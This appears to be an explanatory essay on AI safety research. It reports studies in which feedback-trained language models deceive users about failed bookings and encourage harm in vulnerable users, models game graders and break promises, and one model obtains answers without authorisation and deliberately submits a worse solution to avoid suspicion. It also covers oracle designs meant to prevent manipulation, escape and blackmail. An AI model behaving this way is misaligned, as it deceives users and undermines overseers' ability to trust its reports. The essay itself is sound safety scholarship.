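In the *Science* experiment, researchers chose the direction of the change. The *Nature* experiment tested a working commercial algorithm, but it couldn't show whether the algorithm promoted those posts because users click more once their opinions have shifted. The shift could instead be a side effect of showing people what already held their attention. Russell's claim that the algorithms learned to modify people therefore remains plausible but unproven.

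### Language models trained on approval

The evidence for language models is more direct, though it comes only from simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

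In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when told about the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Although the model could only output text, it learned to influence what simulated people did outside the conversation.

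Most real users wouldn't reward harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues also ran a version of a therapy-like setting in which only 2 per cent of users did. The model saw a short description of each user, and those of this minority suggested they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. It learned to encourage these users' harmful wishes and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The result held without descriptions of gullibility, as long as something in the text distinguished the two groups.

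A calculation shows why the training produces targeting. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement gains one point of approval from each of them and loses one from everyone else. Encouraging everyone changes the average by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points, while encouraging only the susceptible users raises it by 0.02. That gain is small, but no lower ratings offset it.

When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the targeting, as the trained model scored no worse than the original. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also used a second model to remove training conversations it judged harmful. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model instead learned to steer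 users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

The conversations lasted one or two turns, so the model didn't need a long-term plan to learn any of this. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

Similar behaviour appeared in models from Google's Gemma 2 family with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by the standards of 2026. The simulated users are a larger source of uncertainty, because a language model playing a vulnerable person may be much easier to please or mislead than a real person. Training on real users' ratings could also reward honesty more often, especially where people soon find out that they have no ticket.

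### What newer models do

Newer models often reason about the process that scores them, which developers call the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether this affects what models do. A model that seeks a high score from the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intent, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership favoured different behaviour. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse.

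Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The models came from the reinforcement learning run that produced OpenAI's o3, but had no safety training. Copies of a version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 programming tests, later versions were also more likely to do what the grader rewards.

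Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat shifted by 86 percentage points.

These results count against the view that trained models are indifferent to what earns reward. They don't quite refute Turner, who uses "reward optimiser" to mean a system that would rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without the reward. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish its task hasn't chosen reward over the task. Højmark and colleagues' measure also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

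Developers' own reports contain signs of the same tendency in 2026 models. Højmark and colleagues cite a report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned. The evaluator METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

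A model that seeks a grader's approval has a reason to influence whatever the grader responds to. That may include test files if the grader is a program, and it includes the grader's beliefs if the grader is a person. In one test, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

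Someone who asks a language model for a Go move in ordinary use isn't grading it. Højmark and colleagues expect a model that learned to seek approval to be less predictable in this situation, since there is no longer any approval to seek. It may also behave as if it were being graded, because models sometimes fail to distinguish grading from ordinary use.

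## Systems that only answer questions

An oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. It has no browser, payment card or robot arm, so it seems to offer the benefits of a very capable system at little risk. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes count generative models, such as language models, as a kind of oracle. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) list several early proposals for restricting an oracle further. For example, it could answer only yes or no, or its operators could reset it after each question so that it can't influence a user over many conversations.

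An oracle, a system that only answers questions, can affect the world through its answers even if its confinement is perfect, with no stray radio signals and no software flaws, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Whether it also steers events depends on what it is rewarded for. Rewarding accurate forecasts can encourage steering when the forecasts change what people do, because the oracle could earn reward by choosing forecasts that make themselves come true. Weather forecasting doesn't create this incentive, because a forecast doesn't change tomorrow's weather.

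### Forecasts that change what happens

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it thinks the applicant is likely to default, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a warning of heavy traffic persuades drivers to take another road. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both effects.

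Armstrong and O'Rourke use a simple numerical example. A company would make a profit of 6 if nobody read a forecast about it. If investors and customers read a forecast of x, then

profit = 0.7 · 6 + 0.6 · x

A forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, so publishing it makes it wrong. Correcting the forecast to 7.8 raises the profit to 8.88. Only a forecast of 10.5 comes true, because 4.2 + 0.6 · 10.5 = 10.5. This is a self-confirming prediction, a forecast that comes true partly because people read it. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could learn to answer 10.5. That answer would raise the company's profit by 75 per cent, even if the oracle had no goal concerning the company.

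The oracle wouldn't need to plan this. If its developers retrain it on each year's results, its forecast goes from 6 to 7.8 to 8.88 and so on, getting 40 per cent closer to 10.5 each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges like this under certain conditions, including that outcomes don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. If readers' reactions added 1.2 · x to the profit instead of 0.6 · x, the forecasts would go from 6 to 11.4 to 17.9 and keep growing.

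Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if its predictions are the best possible ones for the data they bring about. Another model may make smaller errors by bringing about data that are easier to predict. To put numbers into one of their examples, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2q, where q is the published chance of heads. A forecast of 0.75 is right, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 is too high, since the true probability is then only about 0.77, but its average squared error is lower, about 0.183, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

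Rewarding a system for accurate forecasts can create an instrumental control incentive, in this case to make the world more predictable. The reward can even favour a slightly false forecast over a true one.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that such effects invalidated any economic forecast published with enough authority. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts that three later scholars answered that a correct forecast exists in principle if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, it must equal the outcome at some point.

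When a forecast affects the event it predicts, more than one forecast may be accurate. A bank might survive if people read that its chance of failing is 1 per cent, and fail if they read that it is 99 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate, so rewarding an oracle for accuracy doesn't favour the one under which the bank survives. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that it is always possible to efficiently find calibrated forecasts, meaning forecasts whose stated probabilities match how often things happen, but warns that these are not always desirable.

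If people respond abruptly, there may be no single correct forecast. Suppose everyone avoids a road when the published chance of a jam is above 50 per cent and uses it otherwise. A forecast of 50 per cent or less then causes a jam, and a higher forecast prevents one, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo that holds however people respond. Many ordinary methods of continual learning produce a series of models, and a model picked at random from that series is approximately stable on average.

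### Rewarding only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle never earns reward for an answer that anybody reads. When it has produced an answer, chance decides what happens next. Usually the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people see the answer. Occasionally there is an erasure instead. Nobody ever sees the answer, an automatic system waits for the real outcome, and the oracle's reward depends on how close it came. In symbols,

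R = I_E · S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E is 1 if the erasure E happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)².

The expected reward is P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]. The oracle can't change P(E), and when an erasure happens, F can't depend on o because nobody has read o. The best answer is therefore

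o = E(F | E)

which is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. For the company in the example, this is 6.

The oracle gains no reward by persuading its reader, because the reward is fixed at zero whenever people read the answer. If an erasure hides the answer, there is no reader to persuade. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would get the oracle released and, in the ordinary set-up, release would bring the highest possible reward. They therefore don't need to settle how persuasive an AI system can be, which the persuasion trials measured only for today's models and small requests.

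They tried the design on 26 imaginary companies whose profits would range from 0 to 25 if nobody read the forecasts. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units received a company's number and predicted its profit. It learned only from cases where its forecast was erased unread. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, because publishing a forecast makes the actual profit 1.3 times the forecast. By their formula, the average squared error on published forecasts should settle at about 19, which is a typical error of more than 4 units of profit. The experiment illustrates this loss of accuracy, but the case for the design's safety still rests on the mathematics, because the network couldn't have planned to manipulate anybody.

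The drawback is that each answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. That is often what people want from a warning, such as a forecast of how many people will fall ill if nobody acts. Other questions take extra work to answer usefully. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, somebody has to give the treatment and record the result whenever the answer is erased, even though nobody has seen the oracle's prediction. The oracle also learns slowly. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it has to answer a million questions to get ten thousand scores.

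The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- Nobody sees an erased answer.
- Nothing the oracle outputs can manipulate the automatic scoring.
- Nobody puts the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If they did, the first oracle's best answer would describe a world in which people had read the second one's.
- The oracle chooses its answers to maximise this reward, which trained systems may not do.

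### Short lists of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but allows only answers from a fixed list. In the simplest version, the oracle answers a single question with yes or no. To allow longer answers, developers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only messages shorter than that. Restricting the answers limits how finely the oracle can choose among outcomes, but someone still has to check what each answer would cause, as with the floodgates.

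Suppose the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle has to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward could be

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it named. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Because people read the answer, it can confirm itself. If company A's shares would rise by 5 per cent and company B's by 4 per cent, and investors' reaction to the oracle's choice adds 2 percentage points, the oracle earns the full reward for naming either. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives one.

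Some answers are hard to score. If the oracle recommends a research project and people fund it, they have nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random from the same list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. If people judge the difference subjectively, the oracle can also gain by influencing the judges.

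The oracle's reward must cover only one episode, meaning one question and its outcome. If later rewards also counted, the oracle could give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but together lead to its release.

Giving each part of a question to a separate oracle doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose developers trust any message of up to 5 bits but need a 10-bit answer, so they ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. They may have checked all 32 possible halves, but these can combine in 1,024 ways. If neither reward can be settled until both oracles have answered, each might gain by supplying half of a dangerous message. They wouldn't have to communicate if each could predict the other's answer. The safe procedure is to check the first answer, settle its reward and shut that oracle down before starting the next. This works only for questions whose parts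 people can check separately.

### What the computability theorem rules out

A computability theorem seems to make such precautions pointless. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no procedure can decide, for every program R and every input D, whether running R on D will harm people.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a halting checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. For any program T and input I, somebody could also write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops.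 A checker that could always determine whether a program will cause harm would therefore also solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

The theorem is about every possible program, and it leaves open whether people can show that a particular program is harmless. The paper's own illustration, the busy beaver, is now a good example of the difference between the general problem and a particular case. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before it stops. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, and when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote the paper, nobody knew for certain which programs were busy beavers even among those with five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

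The theorem also rules out only a checker that never allows a harmful program or blocks a harmless one. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a program when there is reason to predict harm and letting it run otherwise. A cautious checker that blocks everything it can't show to be safe is still possible, though it would block many harmless programs.

A short fixed list of outputs makes the check unnecessary. Suppose a simple separate program passes on only "yes" or "no", and sends "no" if the oracle hasn't answered within an hour. People then only have to work out what would follow from each word, not what the oracle will compute or whether it will ever stop. That may be a hard question about people, but it has only two cases. The proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that the program can carry out a harmful operation. The advantage shrinks quickly as the output grows,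 since twenty yes-or-no answers in a row allow more than a million sequences.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They think such restrictions would be no use for a superintelligence, because people would want it to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, with the state of the world as its input. They may well be right about what people will want, but that argument is separate from the theorem.

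### A sealed room and short episodes

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, allow much longer answers and try to remove the motive for misusing them. Their agent exchanges text with a human operator, who sits in a sealed room with the computer and enters rewards between 0 and 1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximize the reward it expects in the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

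Their causal diagram contains two kinds of path from an action to a reward:

action → room → reward in this episode

action → room → outside world → room → reward in a later episode

The outside world can affect the room only between episodes, so anything the agent does to the outside world can change its reward only in later episodes, which it ignores. By Everitt and colleagues' test, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on anything outside the room. Even if it knew how to seize power, it would gain nothing by doing so.

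The agent does have an incentive to influence the operator, who is inside the room. If the operator asks for a solution to a problem, the agent earns its reward for a convincing solution, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could deal with this by trial and error, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument that the solution will fail. They take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten damage in the outside world unless it gets a high reward. But it can act there only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room.

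Cohen and colleagues warn that a diagram without dangerous paths isn't enough, because the agent acts on its own beliefs about the world. It might believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator types. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this belief predicts past rewards just as well as the harmless one.

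Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to bias the agent from the start against explanations that need a lot of memory during an episode. An explanation that uses ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Because a room can be in only so many states, an explanation that also tracks the outside world during the episode should need more cells than one that tracks only the room. With β at 0.5, a hundred extra cells make an explanation's weight 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller. They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless explanations approaches 1.

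The proof assumes that the true explanation is among those the agent considers, that accurate but dangerous explanations need more memory, and that nobody tampers with the computer. The design also needs a room that lets no information out. Cohen and colleagues describe one that blocks every known route, but there may be routes nobody has thought of, just as Layzell didn't expect his circuits to pick up radio signals.

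Even then, the guarantee covers only the long run. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough to make plans for the outside world, but they haven't proved this. Nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Practical learning methods may also produce agents that pursue reward beyond the current episode, as in the experiments by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike.

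### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to train a predictor that never acquires goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out this proposal, called Scientist AI. The paper argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances, which are the means to act. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and very limited affordances. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

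The predictor would take a statement and some context and return the probability that the statement is true. Its developers would first turn most of the training text into records that somebody said something, such as that a certain person wrote that the Earth is flat. They would treat a much smaller part, such as measurements and mathematical proofs, as fact. The predictor would have to account for why people said what they said, always including the possibility that the claim is true. Users could then ask whether the Earth is flat, instead of what a person would say about it.

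*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest version of the safety argument. It requires "consequence-invariant" training, in which developers use a fixed dataset and never reward or select a predictor based on what happens after people read its answers. Like the erasures in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, this keeps readers' reactions out of the training signal.

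The predictor can still forecast those reactions, so its answers needn't describe a world in which nobody reads them. In the company example, it could report that publishing 6 would lead to a profit of 7.8, and that publishing 10.5 would lead to 10.5. A separate program would decide what to publish, using rules that people can inspect. If several forecasts would confirm themselves, as with the bank, the program's choice would still determine which one came true.

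Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones at any given level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one random predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a billion. These numbers are illustrative. The paper argues that R and C should be small but does not measure them. The bound resembles the limit on what n bits of output can achieve, which also multiplies a random device's success rate by a maximum factor.

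The argument that R is small applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. To enable such a harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger consistently across many questions, which a random network would almost never do. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built around the predictor, or harms that could follow from one ordinary mistake, like opening the floodgates. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so a hazard that the data don't reveal could go unnoticed.

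Some critics doubt that training a system only to predict will keep it from pursuing goals. The forum post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the best predictor probably pursues goals, because goal-directed reasoning is more general than rules of thumb. One reply is that developers fit predictors to past observations, which the model can't change. I think training on the past removes the reward for steering events but doesn't settle what the model will do once people read its forecasts. One model might forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast, while another might give a forecast that comes true because people read it. Both would give the same answers about a past in which nobody read their forecasts.

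Feedback could also return between training runs. Bengio and colleagues would let developers add the observed consequences of one predictor's answers to the next predictor's training data. This is much like the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues describe, which moves the forecast in the company example towards 10.5 even though no single round of training rewards influence. Recording which forecast people had read would help, because a later predictor could then learn how profits respond to forecasts.

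Another forum post, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that even an honest answer could be dangerous. A question about how to cure cancer might get a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, so a predictor that only reads would fall behind systems that can experiment. A commenter replied that simple assumptions help a lot, for example that causes usually come before effects and that people are usually right when they write about causes.

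Bengio expects people to want AI agents as well as systems that only answer questions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours published in May 2026, he described first using the predictor as a guardrail, which would estimate the harm from an agent's proposed actions and block the dangerous ones. A capable agent trained separately from the guardrail might find actions that the guardrail misjudges. In the longer term, he therefore plans to train the two together as one network, which would choose actions by estimating how likely each is to achieve the user's goal safely. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

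LawZero is still building the predictor. In July 2026, it announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating its core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). The published bound covers a single predictor that answers questions, so an agent built from it would need a separate safety argument.
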